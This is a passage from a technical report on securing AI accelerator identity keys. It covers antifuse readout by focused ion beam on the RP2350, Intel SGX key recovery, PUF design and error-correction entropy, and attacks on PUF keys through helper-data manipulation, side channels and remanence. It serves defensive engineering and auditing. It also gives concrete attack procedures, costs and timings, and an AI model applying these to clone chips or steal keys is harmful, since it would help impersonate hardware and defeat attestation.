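Known methods worked on one cell at a time. A laboratory could cut a thin slice through a cell and image it with a transmission electron microscope, for slightly over $3,000 per sample. At that price, reading a 256-bit key would cost more than half a million dollars. Fine electrical probes could measure cells more cheaply.

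In 2024 Raspberry Pi invited researchers to attack its new RP2350 microcontroller. The chip, made on TSMC's 40 nm process, has an antifuse memory from Synopsys, a large supplier of ready-made circuit designs. Zonenberg and colleagues imaged this memory with a focused ion beam, an instrument that chip makers use to find faults. The beam charges the surface of the exposed silicon. The charge leaks away at a written antifuse but builds up at a blank one, and the difference shows as bright and dark spots in the image, so the researchers could read a whole field of cells at once.

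The researchers needed two practice chips and about three days to work out how the chip arranged its data. They then imaged 4,096 bits in roughly an hour, not counting preparation. They estimate that a new target would take a day of preparation and a few hours on the instrument. The process destroys the chip. The instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but the University of Washington rents one to companies for $200 an hour, plus $165 an hour for staff, so four hours would cost $1,460. IOActive's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025) likewise concludes that an attacker with the right equipment could extract the contents "in a matter of days".

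The method doesn't always recover the whole key, because two cells share each electrical contact and the image shows only whether at least one of them holds a 1. If the partner cells are blank, as the researchers think likely in many products, the image reveals the whole key. If the partners hold a second random value, the attacker must guess the key bit wherever the image shows a 1. For two random 256-bit values, that happens at about 192 positions, and the key bit at each is 1 with probability 2/3. The best single guess is then right with probability (2/3)¹⁹², or about 2⁻¹¹².

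The researchers suggest a stronger version of this defence for chips already on the market. If the partner cell always holds the opposite bit, every position shows a 1 and the image does not reveal the stored bits. This doubles the number of fuses but needs no new masks. They expect someone will eventually read the two cells separately, so it only delays extraction of the secret.

In the longer term, they advise encrypting the fuse contents and scattering the decryption circuit among the chip's ordinary logic. The circuit is hard to find among millions of gates, whereas a memory block has a regular pattern that is easy to spot. They also advise against storing valuable, long-lived secrets that many devices share, such as a class key.

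### Getting the keys without a microscope

An attacker who takes a chip apart to extract its identity destroys the chip. A clone can still use that identity, for example to make the destroyed accelerator seem present in a data centre. But an owner who wants to sell a working accelerator and keep a copy of its identity needs a method that leaves the chip intact. CHIPS Alliance calls countermeasures against such methods the most critical, because a successful attacker could silently impersonate a chip that is in service.

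The RP2350 challenge also produced attacks of this kind. *Security through Transparency*, an overview of the results, describes five attacks that used brief voltage disturbances, electromagnetic pulses or laser light to make a locked chip misbehave. Some reopened debug ports that the chip had disabled. Another participant had already shown in December 2024 that such a fault could expose the fuse contents.

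The published recovery of fused keys from Intel processors also used the chip's own circuits. In 2020 Mark Ermolov of the security firm Positive Technologies reported a flaw in the permanent boot code of Intel chipsets. Each chipset's fuses held a key encrypted under a hardware key that Intel used for an entire chipset generation. Ermolov expected attackers to extract that shared key eventually. In August 2024 he announced that his team had used an internal debug mode to recover both SGX root secrets, the provisioning key and the seal key, from a processor in Intel's low-cost Gemini Lake family. Intel replied that the researchers had physical access to the machines, which lacked earlier fixes and which the manufacturer had not locked down properly.

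The relevant defences in Intel's case are erasing secrets before enabling debug access, blocking software access to the fuses, and making the boot code resistant to faults. Shielding the fuses would not have helped.

### How far this carries over to an accelerator

Zonenberg and colleagues expect the physical effect behind the RP2350 readout to apply to antifuses from many foundries and on many process nodes, but they demonstrated it only at 40 nm. An accelerator's cells and contacts are much smaller, which makes them harder to expose cleanly and to tell apart. If the accelerator uses eFuses, the attacker may not need the new method, because a conventional electron microscope can show which links are broken.

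An accelerator's fuses are harder to reach because the die may sit next to memory stacks on a shared base and under many layers of wiring, and the fuse block takes up a tiny part of it. These obstacles slow down a good failure-analysis laboratory, but chip makers' own laboratories deal with them routinely. The difficulty of practising the attack on other chips of the same model matters more. An RP2350 costs about a dollar and anyone can write test patterns into its fuses, whereas an accelerator can cost tens of thousands of dollars and its vendor locks most of the fuses before sale.

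With Caliptra, an attacker who reads the fuses gets only *C* and must still find the obfuscation key. If it is a class key, finding it is a large one-off project, perhaps within reach of a state or a well-funded company. The RP2350 work does not measure how hard the key is to find, because the researchers did not have to break any encryption.

Following the Caliptra specification is only weak evidence that a chip can resist such a laboratory, because CHIPS Alliance's threat model excludes attacks that open the package or strip layers from the chip. CHIPS Alliance does ask vendors to shield the fuses and to make sure that reading them this way at least ruins the chip. The vendors' success depends on the fuse block they buy and the layout around it.

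### Erasing the secret at scrap

A burned fuse cannot return to 0, so a factory erases a secret by burning every bit to 1, a process called zeroization. CHIPS Alliance requires chips to support zeroization of both the seed and the owner's random value if their makers want certification under the US standard FIPS 140-3. Zeroization is the only kind of write that a locked partition still accepts.

In OpenTitan, software erases a partition word by word. It should first burn a marker that labels the partition as erased, so the chip can resume erasing after a power failure. The controller switches off error correction for these writes and burns the check bits too. It then reports how many bits in the word are set, which lets the tester confirm the result without seeing the secret.

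Anyone who can trigger this command can also destroy the identity of a working chip. CHIPS Alliance asks vendors to require authorization for it but does not specify how. The vendor's choice of method matters because, under the provisioning guide, a chip can enter the scrap state, a lifecycle state where erasure takes place, from any other state without a password.

A die with a broken power supply or fuse controller can't erase anything. If it received its secret before it failed, the fuses still hold the encrypted seed, and the ion-beam method can read it without a working chip. The factory has to count such dies and physically destroy them.

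## Deriving the secret from a physically unclonable function

A fuse keeps its bit when the power is off, so an ion beam can read it in a dead chip. Most PUFs avoid this by not storing the secret. Each time the chip starts, it measures small manufacturing differences in its own circuits and computes a key from them, and the key disappears when the power goes off. No two measurements are quite the same, so the chip needs helper data to correct the errors, and the designer must ensure that this data does not help an attacker guess the key.

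### SRAM, ring-oscillator and breakdown PUFs

Many PUFs use static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside processors. Each SRAM cell contains two inverters connected in a loop and has two stable states. At power-up, the slightly stronger side determines whether the cell settles at 0 or 1. Masoumian, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs*, list the features of modern transistors that matter most to this mismatch: the height of the fin that carries the current, the length of the channel, the thickness of the insulating oxide and an electrical property of the gate metal. A cell with a large mismatch settles at the same value almost every time, but a nearly balanced one can settle at either.

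A ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of inverters, which never settles, so it produces a steady stream of pulses. The chip counts the pulses from two identically designed loops and outputs a 1 if the first loop is faster. Sixteen oscillators form 120 pairs, but the 120 results contain at most about 44 bits of randomness because they all follow from the order of the sixteen speeds.

An oxide-breakdown PUF works like an antifuse. The chip applies a high voltage to two identical transistors, and the one with the weaker insulation breaks down first. Via PUFs use the vertical connections between metal layers, which designers draw so small that about half fail to form. Both kinds give very stable bits. But in both, the pattern is a permanent physical feature, so an attacker with a laboratory may be able to image it, as with ordinary antifuses.

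Breakdown PUFs can be made to match. MIT's *Chip-processing method could assist cryptography schemes to keep data secure* describes a design in which two neighbouring chips on a wafer share the same breakdown events, so that they can later authenticate each other without a server. All About Circuits reports that the paired fingerprints agreed in 98.4% of positions, with a native error rate of 0.4%, on a 65 nm process. Chips match this way only if engineers design them to. But "unclonable" only means that nobody can copy a finished PUF's random variation, so it doesn't rule out a layout dishonestly designed to produce matching PUFs.

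### Keys or challenges and responses

*Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation* (Delvaux, Gu and colleagues, 2015) divides PUFs into two categories, which engineers call weak and strong. The names refer to how many possible inputs, called challenges, a PUF has, not to how secure it is. A weak PUF is an array of cells that each give one or a few bits, so its output grows in proportion to the chip area. A strong PUF accepts a long challenge and returns a short response. If the challenge is 128 bits long, there are 2¹²⁸ possible challenges.

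A server can authenticate a chip with a strong PUF without using a key. The factory records a list of challenges and responses for each chip, and the server later sends one of the challenges and compares the chip's response with the recorded one. This works poorly for an accelerator that has to identify itself to strangers, because each relying party would need its own secret list, and anyone who copied a list could impersonate the chip. The responses are also strongly correlated because they all come from a small number of circuit elements, and attackers can exploit this (see the next section). Accelerator identities based on certificates need a weak PUF that always produces the same key. A later section covers a separate technique, recognizing a GPU by other measurable quirks.

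### Measuring a PUF

A PUF's error rate is the share of positions at which a later reading differs from the reference reading, and its reliability is 100% minus the average error rate. *ioPUF+* (2025) uses "reliability" only for repeated readings under similar conditions and calls resistance to changes in temperature and voltage "stability". A figure of 99% reliability on a data sheet may therefore refer to a new chip at room temperature.

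**Uniqueness** is the average share of bit positions in which two chips' responses differ, and the ideal is 50%. A good score is weak evidence of security. If the manufacturing process could produce only a million random patterns, uniqueness would still be about 50%, but an attacker could try every pattern in seconds.

**Bias** is the share of a chip's cells that start as 1. A related measure, bit-aliasing, is the share of chips in which a particular cell starts as 1. If cell 17 starts as 1 in every chip, it adds nothing to the secret, even if each chip has equal numbers of ones and zeros.

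Min-entropy, introduced earlier for random number generators, combines these faults in one number. If cells are independent and each is 1 with probability *p*, each contributes −log₂ max(*p*, 1 − *p*) bits. *PUF for the Commons* (2023) reports 59.6% ones in the SRAM of its test devices, which gives 0.75 bits per cell. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) reports 49.87%, or 0.996 bits per cell. Both results come from small embedded devices, but the difference between them is a good reason for an accelerator vendor to measure its own memory.

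Cells can be predictable from their neighbours even when exactly half of them read one. If neighbouring cells match 60% of the time, a long row has only about 0.74 bits of min-entropy per cell. The vendor should check for this correlation in raw readings from many wafers, because hashed keys would look random even if the cells were correlated.

### Errors in new and aged chips

Masoumian and colleagues measured SRAM on two commercial boards with 14 nm chips. The memories had error rates of 4% to 6% when new. An earlier study from the same group, *Reliability Analysis of FinFET-Based SRAM PUFs*, found that noise was low at 16, 14 and 7 nm and that temperature had only a marginal effect.

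Ageing is a bigger problem. While an SRAM cell holds its start-up value, the transistors that produced that value are under stress and slowly weaken, so the cell becomes less likely to start up with the same value. Masoumian and colleagues kept the memories at 75°C for 18 weeks, which they equate to about half a year of normal use. Error rates rose but stayed below 13%. Assuming a constant monthly rise, the researchers projected an increase of at least 36 percentage points over three years. This is probably too pessimistic, because this kind of ageing normally slows down, and their simulation reached only 17.5% on a similar timescale. Several of the researchers work at Synopsys, which sells SRAM PUFs, so they had no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

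For a busy accelerator, 75°C is an ordinary temperature, so the half-year equivalent may be an overestimate. A vendor can counter the ageing by writing the opposite of the start-up pattern into the cells after each reading. This stresses the other transistors and strengthens each cell's preference. In the 14 nm chips, it lowered the error rate below its starting value. The opposite pattern also reveals the secret, so the memory must still be unreadable from outside. Ring oscillators age too. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of ways to make chips last longer, describes a design for programmable chips that reduces the effect by 37%.

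Other designers remove the unreliable cells at the start. Kudva, Sinangil and colleagues (2024), in *High-Density and Low-Power PUF Designs in 5nm*, apply a small electrical disturbance to each cell and exclude those whose output changes. This cut errors by factors of 23 and 39 in their two designs. The researchers work at Nvidia, but their conference paper is not evidence that Nvidia's products contain the circuit. Hunt-Schroeder, Lin-Butler and colleagues (2024), in *3nm Physical Unclonable Function*, reached an error rate of about one bit in 29,000.

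### Recovering the same key each time

Most designs correct the remaining errors with the code-offset construction (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, *Fuzzy Extractors*, 2008). It uses an error-correcting code to turn a message of *k* bits into a longer codeword of *n* bits. Any two codewords differ in many positions, so a decoder can recover the right one when up to *t* bits are wrong.

During enrolment, which the factory carries out once:

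1. The chip reads its PUF and gets the response *R*. It is better to read several times and take the majority value for each cell.
2. The chip chooses a random codeword *C*.
3. It stores the helper data *W* = *R* ⊕ *C*, where ⊕ means that a bit is 1 if the two inputs differ.
4. It hashes *R* to get the key and then erases *R*, *C* and the key.

Later, at each start:

1. The chip reads *R*′, which differs from *R* in a few positions.
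2. It computes *W* ⊕ *R*′. The result is *C* with errors in those same positions.
3. The decoder removes the errors and returns *C*.
4. The chip computes *R* = *W* ⊕ *C* and hashes it to get the same key as before.

For example, a code that repeats one bit three times has only two codewords, 000 and 111. If *R* is 101 and the chip picks 111, then *W* is 101 ⊕ 111 = 010. Later the last cell flips and the chip reads 100. It computes 010 ⊕ 100 = 110, corrects this to 111 by majority vote, and recovers *R* as 010 ⊕ 111 = 101.

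Anyone can read *W*. An attacker who sees 010 knows that *R* must be 010 (if the codeword was 000) or 101 (if it was 111). Eight possibilities have become two, so the attacker has gained two bits of information, which is *n* − *k* for this code. Dodis and colleagues proved that this is the most an attacker can gain from any code of this kind:

remaining min-entropy ≥ min-entropy of *R* − (*n* − *k*)

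The reason is that choosing *C* at random adds *k* bits of uncertainty, while publishing *W* gives away at most *n*.

The hash then condenses what is left into a key. Dodis and colleagues call the whole procedure a fuzzy extractor, and their proof requires giving up more entropy at this step. With a suitable family of hash functions, *m* bits of remaining min-entropy yield *m* − 2 log₂(1/*ε*) + 2 bits that are within *ε* of perfectly random. For *m* = 128 and *ε* = 2⁻⁴⁰, that is only 50 bits. Delvaux, Gu and colleagues point out in *Efficient Fuzzy Extraction of PUF-Induced Secrets* (2016) that designers generally use an ordinary cryptographic hash instead and assume that it loses no entropy. That assumption is reasonable, but a design that relies on it should not be called "provably" secure.

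### A worked example with 1,778 cells

According to Design & Reuse's *SRAM PUF*, which advocates the technology, noise in the field is typically under 10%. If 10% of the bits are wrong, deriving a 128-bit key with a single error-correcting code would need a large decoder, so designers often use two codes in a row.

The inner code repeats each bit seven times. A majority vote gives the wrong answer only if at least four of the seven cells are wrong:

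35(0.1)⁴(0.9)³ + 21(0.1)⁵(0.9)² + 7(0.1)⁶(0.9) + (0.1)⁷ ≈ 0.0027

About 0.27% of the bits are still wrong after the vote. The outer code, BCH(127,64), encodes 64 bits as 127 and corrects up to ten errors per block. Each block needs 7 × 127 = 889 cells, so 128 bits take two blocks, or 1,778 cells.

A block fails if at least 11 of its 127 votes are wrong. On average only 0.35 are, and the binomial formula gives a probability of about 10⁻¹³. With two blocks, the key fails about twice in ten trillion starts. Delvaux and colleagues mention one in a million as a typical limit, so the design has plenty of margin when the chip is new. The margin shrinks quickly as the cells age:

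| Wrong cells | Wrong bits after the sevenfold vote | Chance that the key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 2 in 10 trillion |
| 13% | 0.72% | 6 in a billion |
| 17.5% | 2.1% | 1 in 6,000 |

These figures assume that every cell is equally likely to fail. Delvaux and colleagues warn against this assumption, because some cells are much noisier than others and some chips have more of them. Ageing makes the average even less informative, since a cell whose preferred start-up value has changed is wrong at nearly every start. At 17.5%, most chips would work nearly all the time, while a few would fail often or permanently. A new certificate for the same key can't repair such a chip, because the chip can no longer compute the key.

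### The repetition-code pitfall

The example is secure if every cell contributes a full bit of min-entropy, which gives the response 889 bits per block. The two codes together encode 64 message bits as 889, so *W* reveals at most 825 bits per block and leaves at least 64.

If each cell contributes only 0.95 bits, the response has about 845 bits of min-entropy, and subtracting 825 leaves about 20. The 5% shortfall removes more than two thirds of the guaranteed security. Both blocks together now guarantee only 39 bits. If the true loss were that large, the thousand GPUs imagined earlier could find the key in about ten minutes. At 0.93 bits per cell, the guarantee is almost gone, and adding more blocks of the same kind barely helps.

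Koeberl, Li and colleagues at Intel (2014), in *Entropy loss in PUF-based key generation schemes*, called this the repetition-code pitfall and found that many published designs were too optimistic. With some repetition codes, a key derived from a PUF with less than 66% min-entropy may have no min-entropy left. A threefold code gives the same figure, because *W* contains two public bits for every three cells.

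The pitfall arises because repetition uses seven cells to supply one useful bit, and *W* reveals how the other six compare with it. If cells favour 1, those comparisons help an attacker guess the bit. In the three-cell example, the attacker had to choose between 010 and 101. If 60% of cells are ones, 101 is one and a half times as likely as 010.

Delvaux and colleagues objected in 2015 that the (*n* − *k*) figure is only an upper limit on the loss. They derived the exact loss for repetition codes when bias is the only fault. At a min-entropy of 0.95 bits per cell, or about 51.8% ones, their formula leaves 0.89 bits in each group of seven cells, compared with 0.65 under the general limit. After the BCH code, each block keeps at least 50 bits, and the two blocks together keep about 101. In 2016 they showed that unbiased cells lose no extra entropy in a repetition code when neighbouring cells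 are correlated in a simple, uniform way.

The exact formula gives the better estimate if the vendor has measured the cells and found only bias, while the general bound also covers faults that nobody has modelled. A vendor that has not published raw data should use the general bound. A badly biased memory is inadequate even under the more favourable calculation, which guarantees fewer than two bits per block at the 59.6% ones reported in *PUF for the Commons*.

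### Removing bias and using fewer repetitions

A vendor can remove bias before applying the code. John von Neumann's classic method pairs the cells, discards 00 and 11, and keeps the first bit of 01 and 10. If cells are independent and each is 1 with probability *p*, then 01 and 10 each have probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the output is balanced whatever the bias. The helper data must record which pairs to keep, but this record reveals nothing about the kept bits.

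Maes, van der Leest and colleagues calculate in *Secure Key Generation from Biased PUFs* that the method needs 5,334 cells to produce 1,000 usable bits if 30% of the cells are ones. They reduced this to 2,794 by keeping both bits of each pair and combining them with a repetition code of even length. The second bit of a pair is always the opposite of the first, so it adds no randomness, but a repetition code would have revealed the relation between the two bits anyway. When fewer than 40% or more than 60% of the cells are ones, Maes and colleagues prefer debiasing to adding cells. Debiasing does not help with correlated cells.

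The other remedy is to reduce the number of errors that need correcting. If masking unstable cells lowers the error rate from 10% to 1%, the chip can use BCH(127,64) without repetition. Two blocks then take 254 cells and fail about 1.5 times in ten million starts. At 0.95 bits of entropy per cell, each block is guaranteed 58 bits, compared with 20 before. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) goes further by selecting cells so stable that the code has to correct only one error per block.

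However, Delvaux and colleagues showed that masking amplifies bias. If cells lean slightly towards 1, those that start as 0 are more likely to be close to the tipping point, so the mask removes a larger share of them. The vendor therefore has to measure min-entropy again after masking.

More efficient codes can help where errors remain frequent. *A Robust SRAM-PUF Key Generation Scheme Based on Polar Codes* (2017) applies polar codes, a newer family, to memories with error rates of 15% to 25%, with a target failure rate of one in a billion.

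This takes little room on an accelerator. A 256-bit key, the size of Caliptra's obfuscation key, would need 3,556 cells in the original example. Synopsys' *SRAM PUF* gives the minimum for the company's product as about a kilobyte, or some 8,000 cells. A large accelerator has tens of megabytes of SRAM, so a vendor has little reason to choose a design that works only if every cell is perfect.

### A PUF key that protects a secret in fuses

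A PUF gives each chip whatever key its cells produce. A vendor that wants to choose the secret, or use the same kind of secret in chips with and without a PUF, can encrypt the secret with the PUF key and store the result in fuses. Caliptra works this way when the vendor takes the obfuscation key from a PUF, the source CHIPS Alliance prefers.

Intel patented a way to provision such a chip. Gotze, Iovino and Li (2017), in *Secure provisioning of secret keys during integrated circuit manufacturing*, start from the older practice of encrypting each chip's secret with a class key on its way through the tester. Because one extracted class key would expose every recorded secret, the patent adds a PUF key:

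1. On a first tester, the chip computes its PUF key, encrypts it together with its identifier under the class key, and sends out the result.
2. Intel's key server decrypts the message, checks the identifier and stores the PUF key.
3. At a later stage, a second tester reads the identifier and requests the secret. The server sends the secret encrypted under that chip's PUF key.
4. The chip computes its PUF key again, decrypts the secret and burns it into fuses.

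A thief with the class key now needs recordings from both testers, which can be in different buildings or countries. The patent's main claim covers a version in which the chip derives a public and a private key from the PUF and sends out only the public one, so recordings are useless even to someone who has the class key. But someone who has the class key and controls the first tester could still submit their own public key and receive a secret meant for a chip.

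A second Intel patent, *Fuse attestation to secure the provisioning of secret keys* (Gotze, Li and Iovino, 2014), addresses the risk that a prototype, which may have debug features switched on, could expose a production secret. The chip also sends its configuration fuse settings, encrypted under the PUF key, and the server releases the secret only if those settings match those of a production chip.

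The first patent lets the manufacturer burn either the secret or its encrypted form into the fuses. This is the most important choice in the scheme because, if the fuses hold the plain secret, the PUF protects it only on the way to the chip. A laboratory can then read it from the fuses, as in any other fuse-based design. Patents do not show what Intel built, so a customer would have to ask for the fuse map.

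A PUF can also change how the factory scraps a die. If the secret is encrypted in fuses, the factory can burn them to all ones as before. If the secret comes directly from the PUF, erasing the helper data *W* is not enough, because the cells still exist and someone may have a copy of *W*. *Enhancing Chip Security With Physical Unclonable Functions And Self-Destruction* (Hunt-Schroeder, 2025) proposes driving enough current and voltage through the PUF array to damage it permanently. This can't be done on a die that doesn't power up either, but the SRAM PUF on such a die can't produce a response.

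### The factory still has to enrol and certify the chip

Synopsys advertises SRAM PUFs as "Secure, even in a non-trustworthy supply chain", with no need to handle keys. The claim about key handling is fair if the response never leaves the chip, since there is then no file of secrets to steal. The supply-chain claim is too strong for an identity key. A PUF produces a random number that nobody outside the chip has seen, and a relying party cannot tell that number from one generated on a laptop. The vendor still has to certify the matching public key, and a PUF doesn't stop someone from swapping the signing request as it passes through the tester.

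The tester may also be able to learn the key during enrolment. Delvaux and colleagues note that a vendor can save circuitry by computing the helper data, and taking the majority of repeated readings, outside the chip. The tester then sees *R* and can compute the key, which is no better than injecting an unencrypted secret. Even with on-chip enrolment, a debug command that returns raw PUF readings exposes the key in the same way. An auditor should ask whether such a command exists and when the chip permanently disables it, then try it on finished parts.

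The test program also has to prevent accidental second enrolments, for instance when a chip returns to the line after a failed test. The new reference reading will probably differ in a few cells, so the key changes and no longer matches any certificate already issued. Repeated enrolments also leak information, because an attacker with two sets of helper data from slightly different readings can work out which cells are unstable. Delvaux and colleagues showed in 2016 that this leak reduces the remaining min-entropy if the cells are biased or correlated.

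Many factories run chips hot and at raised voltage for hours to screen out those that would fail early, a step called burn-in. This ages the cells, so enrolling the chip before burn-in uses up part of the error margin before the customer receives it. Enrolling afterwards avoids this, but the vendor then has no PUF-based key to authenticate the die between wafer test and final test.

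## Attacks on keys derived from physically unclonable functions

An attacker can copy an accelerator's identity without reproducing the random variation that makes its PUF "unclonable". Anyone who learns the chip's PUF response can combine it with the public helper data and compute the identity key on a laptop. Researchers have recovered responses or keys by opening the chip, rewriting its helper data, measuring or disturbing the chip as it starts up, and collecting many PUF responses.

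### Opening the chip

Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) made a physical copy of an SRAM PUF. They recorded the start-up values of the original, then edited a second chip's memory with a focused ion beam until it gave an identical response. Slides by the same group, *Invasive PUF Analysis* (Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues, 2013), show that the beam, working from the back of the chip, trimmed selected transistors and that the memory still functioned normally afterwards. According to *Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018), the group read the memory of an ATmega328P, a small 8-bit microcontroller, by recording the faint light that its transistors emit.

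For an accelerator, reading the response matters more than editing another chip to reproduce it, because a thief who has the response doesn't need a matching chip. The Berlin group also read SRAM with a laser. The beam warms one transistor at a time, which creates a tiny voltage, and the current through the memory cell changes only if that transistor is switched on. Scanning the whole memory gives a picture of its ones and zeros. *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, a 2014 review by Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, shows such a picture of an MSP430 microcontroller made on a 180 nm process. An attacker could recover the full response from it.

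The review reports that a laboratory can remove up to 99% of a chip's thickness without changing an SRAM PUF's response. Many engineers had assumed that opening a chip would disturb its PUF and destroy the key, but the review notes that tamper evidence is "generally assumed and seldom verified". Vendors make the response robust to heat, voltage changes and age, which also helps it survive the opening of the chip.

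These results are more than a decade old, and memory cells are now much smaller. On a 5 nm process, an SRAM cell covers about 0.02 square micrometres, so an infrared spot one micrometre across would cover dozens of cells. Small cells make reading harder but do not rule it out, because laboratories have finer instruments, including electron beams.

### Rewriting the helper data

Helper data is often stored in ordinary memory outside the chip. Delvaux and colleagues advise designers to assume that an attacker can write to it as well as read it. Altering the helper data can reveal the key because some changes cause an error only if the secret bits have particular values. The attacker makes a change, restarts the chip and checks whether the chip still works.

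*Key-recovery Attacks on Various RO PUF Constructions via Helper Data Manipulation* (Delvaux and Verbauwhede, 2014) gives a simple example. In one ring-oscillator design, the helper data lists the pairs of oscillators the chip should compare, in order. If an attacker swaps the first two entries, the response stays the same when both pairs produce the same bit, but has two wrong bits when they produce different ones.

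Error correction would normally hide two wrong bits, so the attacker first introduces as many errors as the code can correct. The BCH(127,64) code from the previous section corrects ten errors per block, and five swaps of pairs known to differ produce exactly ten. A sixth swap then makes the chip fail if its two bits differ and has no effect if they match. Real chips are noisy, so the attacker has to repeat each test and compare failure rates. Comparing the first bit of a 128-bit response with each of the others takes 127 tests and leaves only two candidates for the key. At a hundred one-second restarts per test, that would take about three and a half hours.

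Vendors add error-correction margin for old, hot chips. A new chip in a cool room needs little of that margin, which benefits an attacker. The usual formula underestimates the margin required because it wrongly assumes that errors are independent. *DUFT* (2026), a study of SRAM PUFs in microcontrollers, instead sizes the correction from the measured average and spread of the errors. One of its two chips, the STM32F407, needed more than twice as much correction as the other.

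SRAM designs that store a list of unstable cells to skip have a similar weakness. If an attacker changes the list so that the chip reads a neighbouring cell, the attacker can tell from the failure rate whether the two cells have the same value. The plain code-offset method is harder to exploit because flipping one bit of the helper data also flips that bit in the recovered response, so the key is wrong whatever the secret was. But Delvaux and colleagues describe attacks on designs that use several blocks or two codes in a row, where an attacker can work on one part of the secret at a time.

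Identity keys are a convenient target because the chip may publish a public key after each start. Each altered set of helper data can produce a different public key. An attacker can compare these with keys computed from guesses, and so learn more than whether the chip worked.

Delvaux and Verbauwhede also found a 2013 design in which the helper data could outweigh the random variation, letting an attacker choose the key. An attacker would gain little by doing this to a finished accelerator, since no certificate would match the new key. But if the attacker planted the helper data on the test line, before the chip requested its certificate, the vendor would certify a key that the attacker already knew.

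### Protecting the helper data

By 2005, cryptographers had proposed a defence called the robust fuzzy extractor, which comes with a proof that it detects altered helper data. The proof depends on a strict limit to the number of errors that the chip will correct, and *Robust Fuzzy Extractors and Helper Data Manipulation Attacks Revisited* (Becker, 2017) showed that the original version can't correct enough errors for practical PUFs.

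In the earlier design with 889 cells per block, each sevenfold vote fails if four cells are wrong, and the block fails if eleven votes fail. Because 44 badly placed errors can defeat it, the design is guaranteed to correct only 43. At a 10% error rate, a block has about 89 errors, which the code nearly always corrects because random errors are spread out. A chip that enforced the limit of 43 would therefore almost never recover its key. Becker also found attacks on versions that drop the limit. *Non-malleable Fuzzy Extractors* (2024) adds that robustness against an attacker with unlimited computing power requires a lot of min-entropy, which is scarce after a repetition code.

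Designers therefore use simpler checks, most of which Delvaux and colleagues compared in 2015:

| Defence | Effect | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Store a hash of the corrected response and the helper data | The chip stops if the two don't match | The decoder handles the altered data first, and the attacker can rewrite the hash too |
| Store a hash of the key alone | The chip notices a wrong key | An attacker can still count failures |
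| Sign the helper data at the factory | The chip rejects altered data before using it | A signature check at each start, and a public key that nobody can replace |
| Compute the key from the response and the helper data together | Any change gives a different key | Weaker guarantees, and the chip doesn't notice a wrong key |
| Burn the helper data into locked fuses | An attacker can't rewrite it through an ordinary memory | About 14 fuses per key bit in the earlier example |

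Delvaux and colleagues judged that the first method fully protects against attackers who only send commands and helper data to the chip. Becker's attacks two years later undermine that judgement, because they work on constructions of this type. Signing the helper data or storing it in fuses is the better choice for an accelerator, which already has fuses and circuits that check firmware signatures. Both options are expensive on a cheap sensor. Helper data is public anyway, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it from the fuses under a microscope.

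The chip should also limit repeated failures. *Lightweight (Reverse) Fuzzy Extractor with Multiple Referenced PUF Responses* (2018) describes a scheme in which a server corrects the errors and would probably detect an abnormal failure rate. An accelerator that corrects its own errors has to count the failures itself and store the count in memory that survives a restart.

### Measuring and disturbing the start-up

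A circuit's power use depends slightly on the bits it processes. The decoder is a good place to measure because it receives the helper data combined with the secret response. An attacker who changes the helper data in a known way and records the power use over many startups can use statistics to separate the fixed secret from the noise.

Merli, Schuster and colleagues (2011), in *Side-Channel Analysis of PUFs and Fuzzy Extractors*, used side-channel analysis to extract a key from a fuzzy extractor on an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits. Merli, Stumpf and Sigl (2013), in *Protecting PUF Error Correction by Codeword Masking*, attacked the error-correction circuit with power measurements and proposed a defence in which the chip adds a random codeword to the decoder's input each time it starts. In the linear codes that PUFs use, the sum of two codewords is another codeword, so the decoder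 still works, but the attacker can no longer predict the bits it handles. This defence requires a good random number generator on the chip.

Ruchti, Gruber and Pehl (2022), in *When the Decoder Has to Look Twice*, got around the defence by inserting an extra clock pulse while an FPGA was passing bits to its decoder. The pulse can make the circuit misread a bit, and whether this causes an error depends on the secret. The decoder they attacked used the same sevenfold repetition and BCH(127,64) codes as the earlier example. The attack also worked on a masked version, because the timing of the masking step was critical. In another experiment, the attack worked without altering the helper data, so signing the data or storing it in fuses would not have stopped it.

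The PUF circuit can leak too. *Side-Channel Analysis and Countermeasures for Physical Unclonable Functions* (Tebelmann, 2023) describes attacks on two designs based on oscillating rings, one on a 45 nm Spartan-6 FPGA. Even a power sensor built into the same FPGA could pick up the other design's leakage, so an attacker who shared the chip would need no probe. Tebelmann also developed countermeasures and found limits to decoder attacks that rely on a single start, though the decoder measurements were simulated. The survey *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) cites newer work that traced electromagnetic leaks in ring-oscillator PUFs and reduced them with moderate extra circuitry.

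An accelerator should derive its key before any customer's program runs, which removes the threat from a sensor or program in a shared chip. Someone who owns the hardware can still restart it thousands of times with a probe attached. Vendors can look for leaks before they pay for masks. *Early RTL Analysis for SCA Vulnerability in Fuzzy Extractors of Memory-Based* (2020) does this by analyzing the circuit description.

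Another non-invasive attack uses remanence, the tendency of SRAM to keep its contents for a short time after the power goes off. Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann (2013) used this to clone SRAM PUFs in two 65 nm test chips. If an attacker fills the memory with known data and cuts the power briefly, only some cells lose the data and return to their start-up values. The chip then derives a key from bits that are mostly known, which makes the remaining bits much easier to work out. The researchers' slides, *On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs* (2013), trace the weakness to the reuse of ordinary memory as a PUF.

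Small devices still commonly reuse ordinary SRAM as the PUF. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) describes a typical procedure in which firmware reads the start-up values early in the boot and passes them to the fuzzy extractor. Malicious firmware could read them at the same point. An accelerator has ample room for a separate PUF memory that no software can read or write.

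### Modelling a PUF with machine learning

The best-known attacks on PUFs apply to strong PUFs, which answer a huge number of challenges. In an arbiter PUF, two signals race through a row of switches, and the output bit records which arrives first. Each bit of the challenge decides whether one switch lets the signals go straight ahead or makes them cross over. The final time difference is a sum of small delays, one group for each switch:

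*r* = 1 if *w* · *Φ*(*C*) ≥ 0, otherwise *r* = 0

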